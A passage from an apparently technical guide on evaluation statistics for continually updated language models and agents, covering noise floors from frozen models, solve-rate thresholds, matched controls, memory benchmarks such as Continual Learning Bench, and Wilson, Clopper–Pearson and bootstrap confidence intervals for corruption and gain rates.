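On the 200 benchmark problems, the frozen model's single answers at temperature zero showed 9 corruptions and 6 gains, a corruption-to-learning ratio of 1.5. That means 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. When Xu and colleagues ran the comparison twice more, 8.0% and 4.5% of the answers changed. On the borderline problems, the frozen model showed 120 corruptions and 100 gains, which together covered 18.9% of the set.

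One of the 9 corruptions was a geometry problem. The two responses were identical for their first 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence. One reached the correct answer, 180 degrees, while the other made an assumption the figure did not support and reached 120. Over 128 attempts, the model solved this problem 72% of the time in the first test and 75% in the second.

To check whether batching was responsible, Xu and colleagues ran the frozen model on the 200 problems twice with 64 requests in progress at once, and twice with one request at a time. Between the two runs with 64 requests, 16 answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 4 between the two runs with one request at a time. Batching therefore explained most of the changes. The 4 changes that remained without it, 2% of the answers, may come from other customers' requests on the same servers or from lower-level causes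 in the system, and an evaluator who rents a model can't control either.

When a solution has no clearly marked answer, some scoring programs take the last number in the text, which can add to the noise. Xu and colleagues rejected this rule because its errors are close to random, so they move items between right and wrong even when the learner has not changed. In one pilot run, the rule supplied 78% of all extracted answers. A grader that is consistently too strict distorts a comparison less, because it lowers the scores both before and after the update.

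### Solve rate instead of a single answer

Because single answers are so unstable, Xu and colleagues classified each problem by its estimated solve rate, the share of the 128 attempts that were correct. With one cut-off at 0.5, a problem near the cut-off could still switch sides by chance. They therefore used two thresholds:

$$\theta_{\text{high}},\ \theta_{\text{low}} = \frac12 \pm z\sqrt{\frac{1}{4k}}$$

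Here $k$ is the number of attempts and $z$ sets the width of the gap between the thresholds. The square root is the standard error of the measured solve rate when the true rate is 0.5, where the standard error is largest. With $k=128$ and $z=2$, the thresholds are 0.59 and 0.41. A problem counts as solved if its solve rate is at least 0.59 and as unsolved if it is below 0.41. Otherwise, it keeps its state from the previous test.

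On the 200 benchmark problems, this rule reduced the frozen model's corruptions from 9 to 1 and its gains from 6 to 0. On the borderline set, the share of problems that changed state fell from 18.9% to 0.8%.

The baseline run is a weak point because it has no earlier state to keep. Xu and colleagues count a problem as solved there if its rate is at least 0.5. A problem that scores 0.52 in the baseline run and 0.40 in the next test therefore counts as corrupted, although the fall is less than two standard errors of the difference. They also tried excluding every problem whose baseline rate lay between the thresholds. The frozen model then showed no changes, but this removed 325 of the 1,163 problems.

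A solve rate also shows more of what a user would notice. If a problem's rate falls from 0.95 to 0.65, it still counts as solved, but somebody who asks once is seven times as likely to get a wrong answer. The size of each change is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of problems that crossed a threshold.

The main drawback is the number of answers required, about 600,000 for four tests of 1,163 problems with 128 attempts per problem. Fewer attempts may be enough to detect a large effect, but the thresholds have to be further apart. With 16 attempts they are 0.25 and 0.75, and with four or fewer the gap covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so no problem can change state.

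### The noise floor is uncertain too

A single test of a frozen model can fail to detect noise that is present. Xu and colleagues found this while studying a kind of gain called expansion. A problem counts as expanded if the original model failed all 128 attempts at it and the later model solved it at least once. Expansion is supposed to show that training has made the model able to solve a problem it could not solve before.

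A problem with no correct answers in 128 attempts can still have a solve rate above zero. If its solve rate is 1%, it has a 28% chance of producing no correct answers in one test and a 72% chance of producing at least one in the next. It will therefore look like an expansion 20% of the time in an unchanged model. When Xu and colleagues tested the frozen model twice on the AIME problems, 7 of the 25 problems it had not solved the first time appeared to be expansions, each with exactly one correct answer in the second test.

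Requiring at least two correct answers removed all seven, so the noise floor seemed to be 0 of 25. Every training run had begun with a test of the same untrained model, and Xu and colleagues then compared these tests with each other. The eleven tests gave 110 ordered before-and-after pairs, across which the noise floor was 5.8%, with an interval from 3.8% to 7.8%. One self-trained model had expanded 1 of 21 problems, or 4.8%. This would have looked like a small real gain over a floor of zero, but it is slightly below the 5.8% floor.

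They also calculated how many tests a reliable floor would have needed. With four of the eleven tests, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. A study with three trained versions and one frozen control would have four tests from its baseline runs. They needed nine tests for every possible selection to come within two percentage points of the result from all eleven.

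The floor for corruption was also uncertain. On the borderline set, individual pairs of frozen tests showed from 1 to 9 corruptions. Xu and colleagues' original control showed 5, but it had only two tests, while each trained model had four. More tests give a problem more chances to cross a threshold. With four tests, the control had medians of 8 corruptions and 10 gains.

### Corruption above the floor

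Of the 1,163 borderline problems, 711 were at risk in the baseline run. STaR corrupted 106 of these (14.9%) and training on majority answers corrupted 88 (12.4%), compared with a floor of 8 (1.1%). Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with STaR and by 4.0 with training on majority answers.

Across twenty comparisons of frozen tests, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 0.234. More than half of each method's corruptions were drops larger than that (58 of 106 and 60 of 88). In one problem, the model had to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It solved this in 104 of 128 attempts before training on majority answers and in 8 of 128 afterwards. In the wrong answer that Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still converts 199 correctly to 11000111 but counts six ones instead of five.

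The exact counts depend on the rule for classifying problems. The table shows corruptions under four rules, with a frozen control of two tests.

| Rule | Frozen model | STaR | Majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 39 | 111 | 117 |
| Two thresholds, 128 attempts | 5 | 106 | 88 |
| Two thresholds, 16 attempts | 7 | 64 | 69 |
| Borderline baselines set aside | 0 | 53 | 55 |

Both methods corrupted far more problems than the frozen model did under every rule, so the finding that training did damage doesn't depend on which rule is used. But the ranking of the two methods changed with the rule, and the counts for training on majority answers varied a lot between seeds, so Xu and colleagues draw no conclusion about which method did more damage.

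The rates of 12 to 15% come from problems chosen because their results could easily change, so they don't describe mathematics problems in general. Xu and colleagues gave the model 10,999 problems eight times each, found 1,611 with a solve rate between 0.25 and 0.75, and kept the 1,163 closest to the middle. They then measured the baseline afresh with 128 attempts, so luck in the selection could not create corruption. On the 200 ordinary benchmark problems, the two methods corrupted 1 and 2, compared with a floor of 1.

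The study's substantive results all come from one model family and only three rounds of training. According to the study, the borderline problems were almost certainly in the model's original training data, so some of the damage may be to memorised answers more than to reasoning. The study is strong evidence that self-training can corrupt borderline items while accuracy rises, but it tells us little about how often this happens elsewhere.

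### Calculating the floor instead of measuring it

If an evaluator already has many attempts at each item, they can use the formula for independent attempts to estimate the floor without running the learner again. They estimate each item's solve rate, simulate two tests at that rate, and count the apparent changes. Xu and colleagues compared this calculation with their measurements on the borderline set. It predicted a median of 3 gains and 4 corruptions between two tests, and they measured 4 gains and 3 corruptions. The largest change in solve rate was 0.203 in the calculation and 0.234 in the measurements.

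The agreement was close because the attempts behaved almost exactly like independent draws. On the AIME problems, Xu and colleagues found that results varied no more between the eleven baseline tests than expected by chance. They might vary more on a different server or after a software change. A few tests of the frozen learner are enough to reveal a large difference of this kind.

The calculation fails for single answers at temperature zero. In theory, the model then always chooses the most likely token, so no results should change, but 18.9% of the borderline problems did. The calculation also underestimated the floor for expansion, giving 4.4% when the measured floor was 5.8%. A problem with no correct answers in any of the eleven tests gets an estimated solve rate of zero, so the simulation never solves it, although the real model occasionally might.

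### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's score changes after treatment, since people also score differently when they simply take a test again. In 1991 Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in a score by the standard error expected from the test itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to language models, treating each question as a patient and its estimated solve rate $\hat p$ as the score:

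$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{\hat p_{\text{after}}-\hat p_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{before}}^2+\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{after}}^2},\qquad \mathrm{SEM}=\mathrm{SD}\sqrt{1-r}$$

SEM is the standard error of measurement, SD is the standard deviation of solve rates across questions, and $r$ is the reliability of the test. To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten attempts at each question in half and measured how well the halves agreed. A change counts as reliable when the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual limits for a 5% error rate.

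Cacioli used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and compared two pairs of models with seven or eight billion weights. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. By the index, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the paper gives the number of reliably changed questions as 426 in some places and 591 in others.

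Cacioli also compared the index with single answers for the Llama pair. The single answer changed between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change on the index. Those 83 are 25% of the questions flagged by single answers and about 5% of all the questions without reliable change. The abstract misdescribes the 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were wrongly flagged. Of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed, 179 showed no change between right and wrong in the single answer, because a solve rate can change a lot without altering one particular answer.

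These figures depend on the index correctly identifying reliable changes, which it often fails to do for questions of middling difficulty. For each pair of models, it uses the same standard error for every question. On more than half the questions, both models were always right or both were always wrong. These questions have almost no measurement noise, so they lower the shared error enough that a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if a question's true solve rate stays at 0.5, the number of correct answers will differ by at least two between two sets of ten about half the time. Only a difference of five or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

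Cacioli tried to check the results against chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. But judging by the figures, each shuffle seems to have swapped a question's two sets of ten answers as whole blocks. This can turn an improvement into a deterioration but can't make the change any smaller. The shuffling therefore tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the changes exceed the noise. The direct test would be to run one version twice and see how many questions the index flags.

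Many of the changes were still too large to be noise. For Qwen, the median reliable change was 0.90, or nine answers in ten, which is almost impossible for an unchanged question. Reliable losses also outnumbered improvements in physics for Llama but in law for Qwen, and regression to the mean would not obviously produce this difference between the pairs. Cacioli's evidence that questions changed in both directions is convincing for Qwen, but the number that changed in either pair is less certain.

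### The two hundred questions with a frozen control

In the running example, the learner got 160 of 200 questions right in the baseline run, then got 8 of those 160 wrong after the update. The evaluator now asks a frozen copy the same questions, again taking one answer to each. The frozen copy gets 5 of the 160 wrong, including 2 of the 8 that the updated learner got wrong.

| At-risk items | Wrong in the frozen copy | Right in the frozen copy | Total |
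|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the update | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Right after the update | 3 | 149 | 152 |
| Total | 5 | 155 | 160 |

The corruption rate after the update is 5%, and the noise floor is 3.1%. The best estimate of the update's own effect is the difference, 3 questions or 1.9 percentage points. With counts this small, the difference is very uncertain, and calculating a confidence interval for it requires each question's results from both versions.

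The update probably did not cause all 6 of the losses that remain after removing the 2 shared ones. The frozen copy also lost 3 questions that the updated learner got right, so a question can easily go wrong in one run and not in another.

If the two sets of losses were unrelated, they would share about 0.25 questions on average. They share 2, which suggests that some questions are much less stable than others, and that the learner may have been lucky to get these two right in the baseline run.

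The evaluator could learn more by testing both versions 20 more times on each of the 11 questions that either version lost. The comparison should use only the new answers, because these questions were chosen based on the old ones, and including those would bring back regression to the mean. This would still miss any question whose solve rate had fallen but which the updated learner had happened to get right. Finding those requires repeated attempts at all 160 questions.

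## Controls that match the learner in everything but the learning

A frozen control shows how many answers would have changed without an update, but not which part of the update caused the other changes. Suppose the update in the running example added 50 notes about new tax rules to the learner's memory. The updated learner got 8 of its 160 at-risk questions wrong, and the frozen copy got 5 wrong. The evaluator now gives a third copy 50 notes of the same length about gardening, and that copy gets 7 wrong. Counts this small are only weak evidence that most of the extra errors come from the longer memory rather than from the tax rules.

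The third copy is a matched control, a learner that differs from the tested one only in the factor under study, so the choice of control depends on the question being asked.

| Control | What a difference from the tested learner shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No update | The update as a whole changed the answers | Whether content, length, capacity or training itself did it |
| An update of equal size on irrelevant or shuffled content | The content mattered, beyond the amount of training | Whether the control's content did harm of its own |
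| A memory of equal length filled with unrelated text | The content of the notes mattered, beyond their length | Whether the learner used the facts in the notes or only their format |
| The same data learned all at once | Learning in steps changed the result | Whether the order or the repeated rewriting did it |
| The same growth in capacity without new data | Training on the new data mattered, beyond the added capacity | Whether the added capacity made that training more or less harmful |

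### Equal size, different content

Shuffling pairs each training question with another question's answer. This keeps the vocabulary, length and format the same, but it also trains the learner on wrong answers. If the shuffled control corrupts 20 items and the tested learner corrupts 8, the wrong answers may explain the whole difference, so correct material on an unrelated subject is the better control for corruption. Shuffling works better for gains, because it tests whether the learner needed the right answers or only practice with the format.

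With a memory store, the unrelated text has to reach the prompt. Some systems look up only the ten most relevant notes for each question, so unrelated notes, such as ones about gardening, might never be retrieved. The evaluator should match both the size of the store and the amount of text that enters the prompt for each question.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) used controls of matched capacity to study agents, models that work through a task in steps, often with tools. The agents stored skills learned from feedback. One version could retrieve any skill for any task, and another could retrieve only skills from the same kind of task. One rule for repairing mistakes improved overall performance when the agent retrieved it only for the matching kind of task, but caused losses when retrieved everywhere. Over 27 streams of tasks, task-specific memory did better than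 both shared memory and an agent that didn't learn. It also did better in the matched-capacity comparisons. The damage from shared memory therefore depended on where the agent used its skills as well as how many it had.

A control can also add capacity without content. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) expanded a language model from 253 million to 857 million weights by adding 36 blocks to its original 12 layers. Each new block had a gate set to zero, so it contributed nothing at first. On a test batch, the original and expanded models gave identical scores to possible next tokens. This kind of growth therefore corrupts nothing by itself. Other methods stack extra layers without preserving the model's outputs, and for those methods the same control would show damage before any new data arrived.

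Lok then trained the grown model on books and on program code. Its perplexity on the original text (higher means worse predictions) rose from 28 to 481. All 36 additions still gave the model independent ways to change its output, so losing the added capacity did not cause the forgetting. To find out whether the extra capacity reduced or worsened the forgetting, an evaluator would also have to train the original, smaller model on the same books and code.

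### The same data all at once

Some memory systems ask a language model to turn past attempts at tasks into general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared systems that revised their lessons as attempts arrived with systems that drew them from all the attempts at once. The systems that revised as they went scored 17 to 38 points lower. Both kinds had the same attempts to work with, so a lack of useful material can't explain the gap.

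The gap has at least two other possible causes. The model that saw everything together could compare early attempts with late ones, and it rewrote its lessons fewer times. To separate these causes, a further control could receive the attempts in steps, store them unchanged, and draw its lessons once at the end.

A learner trained on everything at once can also show corruption, as Schumann and colleagues found with retrained classifiers. It therefore needs its own baseline run and its own count of corruptions.

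### With memory and without it

For deployed agents, the usual control is the same system with its memory switched off. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds six long tasks around this comparison. Each task is a sequence of problems with a hidden structure that the agent can learn. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and the database changes halfway through. A correct answer earns more reward when the agent uses fewer of its 15 allowed exploratory queries, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers where prices are stored will need fewer queries.

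"Gain" in this benchmark means the improvement due to memory, divided by the room left for improvement:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with memory}}-\bar r_{\text{without memory}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without memory}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. On the database task, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, earned a total of 22.05 out of 40 with memory and 8.20 without. The difference is 13.85 out of a possible 31.80, so the gain is 43.6%.

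Subtracting a system's score without memory from its score with memory separates learning from prior ability, because the same system attempts the same problems both times. In a poker task of 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history won 340 big blinds (the unit of betting), the second-best result of twelve systems. But it won 317 without any memory, so only 23 came from experience, with a standard error of 20. Its high rank by reward therefore mostly reflects poker ability it already had.

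The division matters when systems start from different levels. If memory multiplies scores by 1.17, a system that scores 20% without memory reaches 23.4%, which fills 4% of its room for improvement, while one that scores 80% reaches 93.6%, which fills 68%.

The highest overall gain that Asawa and colleagues found was 25.4%, for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history. They conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of most of their comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, full history had a gain of 20.1% and the memory system Mem0 had 20.2%.

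### What the gain score misses

The score doesn't count spoiled items, so successes can hide them. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had an overall gain of 18.2%, but the totals for each task imply a gain of 75% in sales forecasting and a loss of 25% in poker, where the model won 317 big blinds without notes and 115 with them. Gains can also hide losses within a task, because the score adds up the differences over all its problems.

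Asawa and colleagues already have the data for a better count. Each problem has a result with and without memory, so an evaluator could list the problems the agent solved only without memory. These cases would still not be corruptions as defined here, because the benchmark compares two modes of one system and doesn't retest the agent on old problems after each update.

The control's score is also less certain than the published intervals suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with memory but only once without it. They argue that one run is enough because the order of the problems can't affect a system without memory. But chance can still affect it. Their standard errors for gain are identical to those for reward, so they treat the control's score as exact.

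In one task, the agent estimates survival rates from a series of medical studies. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest reward of all the systems on this task, −0.78, but also the largest gain, 0.80, because gain is measured against its score without memory, which was −1.58. The same model scored 0.58 without memory in the full-history set-up. The two no-memory scores may differ because the notepad system had different instructions, or because the single run was unlucky.

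*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) instead averages five runs without memory and uses that average as the control for every method with the same model and tasks. Any random error left in the average shifts all of those methods' gains equally, so it can't change their ranking. But the shared control doesn't use each method's own prompts, so a difference may come from the prompts rather than from learning.

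The control also has to have no memory. An agent that can read files left by its earlier work has a memory, even if its conversation starts afresh. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) therefore clears the workspace in the sales task, and in a programming task shows the agent only the version of the code from before each repair. Its control uses the same model and mixture of tasks. If a learner changes its weights, the evaluator has to restore the old weights as well as delete the notes.

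Even a clean comparison may not identify which kind of memory helped. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system may keep its conversation history, the state of its tools and a separate store of notes all at once. Switching these off one at a time would show which mattered.

The choice of control can also reverse the conclusion about whether a memory product helps. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory with each of ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every memory set-up did better than the same software without memory. But a developer deciding whether to buy an added memory system needs to compare it with the software's built-in memory, and the added system scored lower in 11 of 50 such comparisons.

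### Streams with and without something to reuse

AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, varies the tasks instead of the memory. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL's controlled streams of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning. In one kind of stream, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. In a "naive" stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

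If memory helps only in the first kind of stream, the agent is probably carrying over useful content. If it helps equally in both, the benefit may come from practice with the format. The later tasks may be harder in one stream than in the other, so each stream also needs a run without memory.

AgentCL measures plasticity, stability and generalization separately. Plasticity is how well an agent learns from new tasks, measured on its first pass through the stream. Stability is how well it keeps what it learned. To measure this, the evaluator freezes the memory so the agent can't relearn during the test, then repeats the earlier tasks. Generalization is how well the agent does on tasks that weren't in the stream. Plasticity and generalization can diverge, as they did for the workflow memory that Dong and colleagues tested.

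Asawa and colleagues use "stability" differently, to mean the part of the gain that comes from the first problem of each new stage, before the agent has had any feedback in that stage. This measures how well old knowledge carries over to new conditions. In poker, only 5 of the 120 hands open a stage, so stability has a weight of about 4% in that task's score, and on the first hand the memory is still empty. A low value is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. AgentCL repeats earlier tasks, which is closer to a test for corruption, especially if the evaluator counts the individual tasks that the agent no longer solves.

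### Matched training runs

Xu and colleagues matched whole training runs. In their first comparison, one method trained on the 60 AIME competition problems themselves and kept 50 examples per round, while another kept 247 from a separate stream. Either the source of the problems or the fivefold difference in the number of examples could have explained the result. They then gave every method the same stream of problems, about the same number of examples and the same test.

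| Solutions used for training | Examples kept in the first round | Change in AIME accuracy, by seed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, if they agreed with its majority answer | 250–251 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 |
| The model's own, if correct (STaR) | 220 | +1.8 |
| A stronger model's, if correct | 246–248 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 |

Xu and colleagues say that only the source of the correctness filter changes. This is accurate for the first two methods, except that STaR's volume is slightly smaller. But the stronger model's solutions went through the same filter as STaR's, so the last two rows differ in which model wrote the solutions. The large improvement is therefore evidence that better solutions help, not that one filter is better than another.

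Even on matched data, the results varied between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained both self-training methods with three seeds and compared them on a matched subsample of 175 problems. For training on majority answers, the corruption-to-learning ratio was 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so only the first run gained more problems than it corrupted. STaR's ratios were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45. Training on majority answers therefore looked less destructive than STaR with the first seed but more destructive with the other two. Three seeds are enough to show that training on majority answers is unstable, but not to estimate its average ratio precisely.

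The order of the tasks is another source of variation. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five continual-learning methods on five image datasets, with 11 task orders for each dataset. They also varied how many layers they trained, from the last block to the whole network. The ranking of the methods changed with the layers trained, but it changed more for some task orders than for others, and for some it stayed similar throughout. A comparison made with one task order and one choice of trained layers may therefore not apply to others, even if the learner and its control match perfectly.

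When data arrives as a continuous stream, the evaluator also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that different ways of splitting the stream can produce different numbers of tasks, which makes task-by-task comparisons ill-defined. The learner and its control need the same task boundaries, and the evaluator should set them before seeing the results.

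### When growth changes length and cost

An update can change how much a learner writes. When Xu and colleagues trained their model on the stronger model's solutions, it picked up that model's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. An answer that is cut off usually counts as wrong, so the method that improved the model most appeared to be the most destructive. Xu and colleagues therefore excluded its corruption counts. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens didn't solve the problem, since 36 to 46% of the answers still ran over.

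One objection to matched controls is that no limit on output length is fair to both learners. Using the same limit penalises the learner that writes more, but raising the limit for that learner gives it extra computation. And if the update causes the extra length, forcing the learners to write equally long answers removes part of the effect that the evaluator wanted to measure. Memory systems can also make a comparison unequal by costing more to run. Running GPT-5.4 on the tasks of Asawa and colleagues cost $18.40 with the full conversation history and $62.80 with a memory system called ACE. For $62.80, the model with the full history could have made three attempts at each problem.

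No single comparison can hold everything equal, but an evaluator can choose the one that fits the question. If the deployed product has a length limit, its users receive the cut-off answers, so these count as corruption and both learners should have that limit. To measure what the learner still knows, both need a limit high enough that neither reaches it.

If no practical length limit is high enough to avoid cut-off answers, the evaluator can calculate a range. Suppose 5 of the 8 corruptions in the running example are cut-off answers. If all 5 would have ended correctly, the update corrupted 3 items. If none would have, it corrupted 8. Leaving out the cut-off answers is riskier because harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the remaining items would be too easy.

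The evaluator can handle cost in the same way, by comparing the learners once with equal attempts per question and once with equal total spending. If the update causes damage in both comparisons, the difference in cost doesn't explain it. If the results disagree, the evaluator has to state the budget along with the result. Imperfect matching weakens a claim that the update's content caused the damage more than it weakens a claim that users now get worse answers.

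### What should be equal

Apart from the factor under study, the learner and its control should have the same:

- **Items:** the same questions, answer key and grader.
- **Prompts:** the same instructions and worked examples, and the same amount of retrieved text unless memory length is under study.
- **Decoding:** the same temperature, number of attempts and software, with requests to both mixed together.
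- **Length limit:** the same limit, with the share of cut-off answers reported for each learner at every test.
- **Number of checkpoints:** the same number of tests.
- **Data volume:** the same number of examples after filtering and the same number of training steps.
- **Task order:** the same sequence and the same boundaries between tasks, repeated over several orders.
- **Seeds:** the same number of independent training runs, all scored on the same items.

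## Confidence intervals for corruption and gain

In the running example, the learner later got 8 of the 160 questions it had answered correctly wrong, a corruption rate of 5%. Before calculating a confidence interval, the evaluator has to decide whether that rate describes these 160 questions, all questions of the same kind, or all the learners that the same training method could produce.

### Three populations

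*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

A learner that always solves 160 of 200 questions and never solves the other 40 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. Repeating the test will not change that, so the confidence interval has no width. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. If the evaluator asks each question 20 times and treats the 4,000 answers as independent, the interval is 1.2 points either way, which is too wide for benchmark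 accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy. Real data are less extreme. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of repeated code tests in which such a pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Keller and colleagues, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

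The same choice arises with corruption. If the 160 questions test exactly the facts that users rely on, the 8 losses are a complete count for that test, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the learner would answer the same way again. If the questions represent others like them, there is also sampling error. The intervals below treat the running example's questions as a sample.

Training runs are a third population. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a language model a new labelling task under a constraint meant to protect old skills. They applied the constraint before or after the optimizer (the algorithm that turns training signals into weight changes), either as one combined rule or as separate rules for different kinds of old question. Over eight seeds, the later placement lowered accuracy on 23 old questions by 90.8 points under the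 combined rule, but by only 26.1 under separate rules. The difference of 64.7 points had a 95% interval from 38.7 to 90.6. On 120 other old questions with the same scoring, the difference was −1.7 points. As Ma and colleagues state, the interval for the 23 questions covered variation between seeds on fixed questions, so it did not account for the possibility that those questions were unusual.

A 95% confidence interval for corruption or gain is the average over seeds plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is 2.4 with eight seeds, 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. Two runs by Cho and colleagues averaged a gain of 3.32 points, but with so few seeds the interval runs from −61 to +68 points.

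### An interval for a single rate

The simplest interval for 8 corruptions in 160 adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.6% to 8.4%. But it uses the standard error that belongs to a true rate of exactly 5%, and a higher true rate would have a larger one. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed testing each possible true rate with its own standard error and keeping those that fit the data. For $x$ corruptions among $n$ at-risk items, with $\hat p=x/n$ and $z=1.96$, the limits are

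$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the example they are 2.6% and 9.6%. For the 14 gains among 40 questions, they are 22% and 50%.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 8 or more corruptions, and its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of 8 or fewer. Here the interval is 2.2% to 9.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often. Wilson's interval has coverage close to 95% on average, but its coverage can be lower for some rates, so an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% should use Clopper and Pearson's.

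### The paired bootstrap

Formulas become awkward when a comparison involves several versions of the learner, related questions or an unusual measure. The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Make a table with one row per item, holding its results in the baseline run, after the update and, if there is one, in the frozen control.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Keep each row whole.
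3. Calculate the corruption rate, or whatever else is under study, from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the limits.

Keeping rows whole makes the bootstrap paired. In the example, accuracy rose by 3 points, with a paired interval from −1.6 to 7.6. Drawing the before and after results separately would give −4.6 to 10.6, because the bootstrap would treat the two runs as if they had used different questions. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) extends pairing to several methods by applying each draw of items to all of them.

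*PAPER2LLM++* (2026) describes a continual learner that uses this interval to decide whether to learn. It tests itself for a weakness reported in a research paper and attempts an update only if the whole interval for that weakness lies above zero. It sorts the results of 2,000 resamples and takes the 50th and 1,950th as the limits. With 1,000 resamples, each limit would depend on the 25 most extreme results, and the tail it cuts off could easily be 1.5% or 3.5% instead of 2.5%. With 10,000, the range is about 2.2% to 2.8%. Extra resamples make the limits more stable but add no information about the learner.

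Percentile limits, which are read directly from the sorted results, tend to be too low for a small rate. The resamples vary around 5% as much as they would if the true rate were 5%. The simplest interval has the same weakness. In 1987 Bradley Efron introduced a corrected version, BCa, which shifts the cut-offs according to the share of resamples below the observed value and the skewness of the data. In the example, it uses roughly the 4.6th and 98.9th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

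| Method | Interval for 8 of 160 |
|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors either way | 1.6–8.4% |
| Bootstrap, percentile limits | about 1.9–8.6% |
| Bootstrap, BCa limits | about 2.4–9.3% |
| Wilson | 2.6–9.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.2–9.6% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions, since the standard error is enough. That is sound advice for a benchmark with thousands of questions. With only eight corruptions, though, the upper limit of the simple standard-error interval is more than a percentage point below Wilson's, and the upper limit matters most to anyone worried about damage. The bootstrap also fails when the sample contains no corruptions, because no resample can then contain one.

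### When questions are related

The bootstrap assumes that the rows are independent. Ten questions about one document are not independent, because an update that damages what the learner knew about the document can make it answer all ten incorrectly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, tested agents whose stored notes carry information about whether each note is still valid. Each agent did the same task three times, once with this information correct, once with it corrupted (for example, an outdated version marked as current), and once with the corruption repaired. Because the three answers share a task, Liu and colleagues kept them together when resampling. The corruption lowered the average score by 35.5 points.

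Some tasks also appeared more than once, because several models had attempted them. Resampling the 298 sets of three answers separately gave an interval from 29.8 to 41.1 points. Resampling the 238 distinct tasks, with all their sets attached, gave 29.4 to 41.9, which is about 10% wider. The change was small because most tasks appeared only once. For another group of tasks, drawn from novels, the loss kept the same direction when whole documents were resampled and when one document at a time was left out.

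Ignoring the groups can do far more harm when they are large. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points with the questions treated as independent and 1.34 with the questions grouped by passage. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. For a change after an update, write $d_i=1$ for a gain, $-1$ for a loss and 0 otherwise. The grouped standard error of the change in accuracy is

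$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Changes in the same direction within a group add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger.

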